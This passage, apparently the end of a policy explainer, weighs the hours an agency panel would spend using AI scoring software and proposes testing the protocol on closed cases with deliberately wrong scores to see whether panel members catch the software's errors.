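| Audit | 25 |
| Total | 108 |

If half the cases needed extra discussion, the total would rise to 158 hours and almost all the time saved would be lost. The panel would then have reason to use AI only if it led to better decisions.

Step 5 is the weakest point because an error that the members share with the software passes without further discussion. The audit would find some of these errors, but only after the decision. An agency should therefore first test the protocol on closed cases, giving one panel some deliberately wrong scores and another panel the same files without scores. If the first panel makes more mistakes, the protocol has not protected it from the software's errors.
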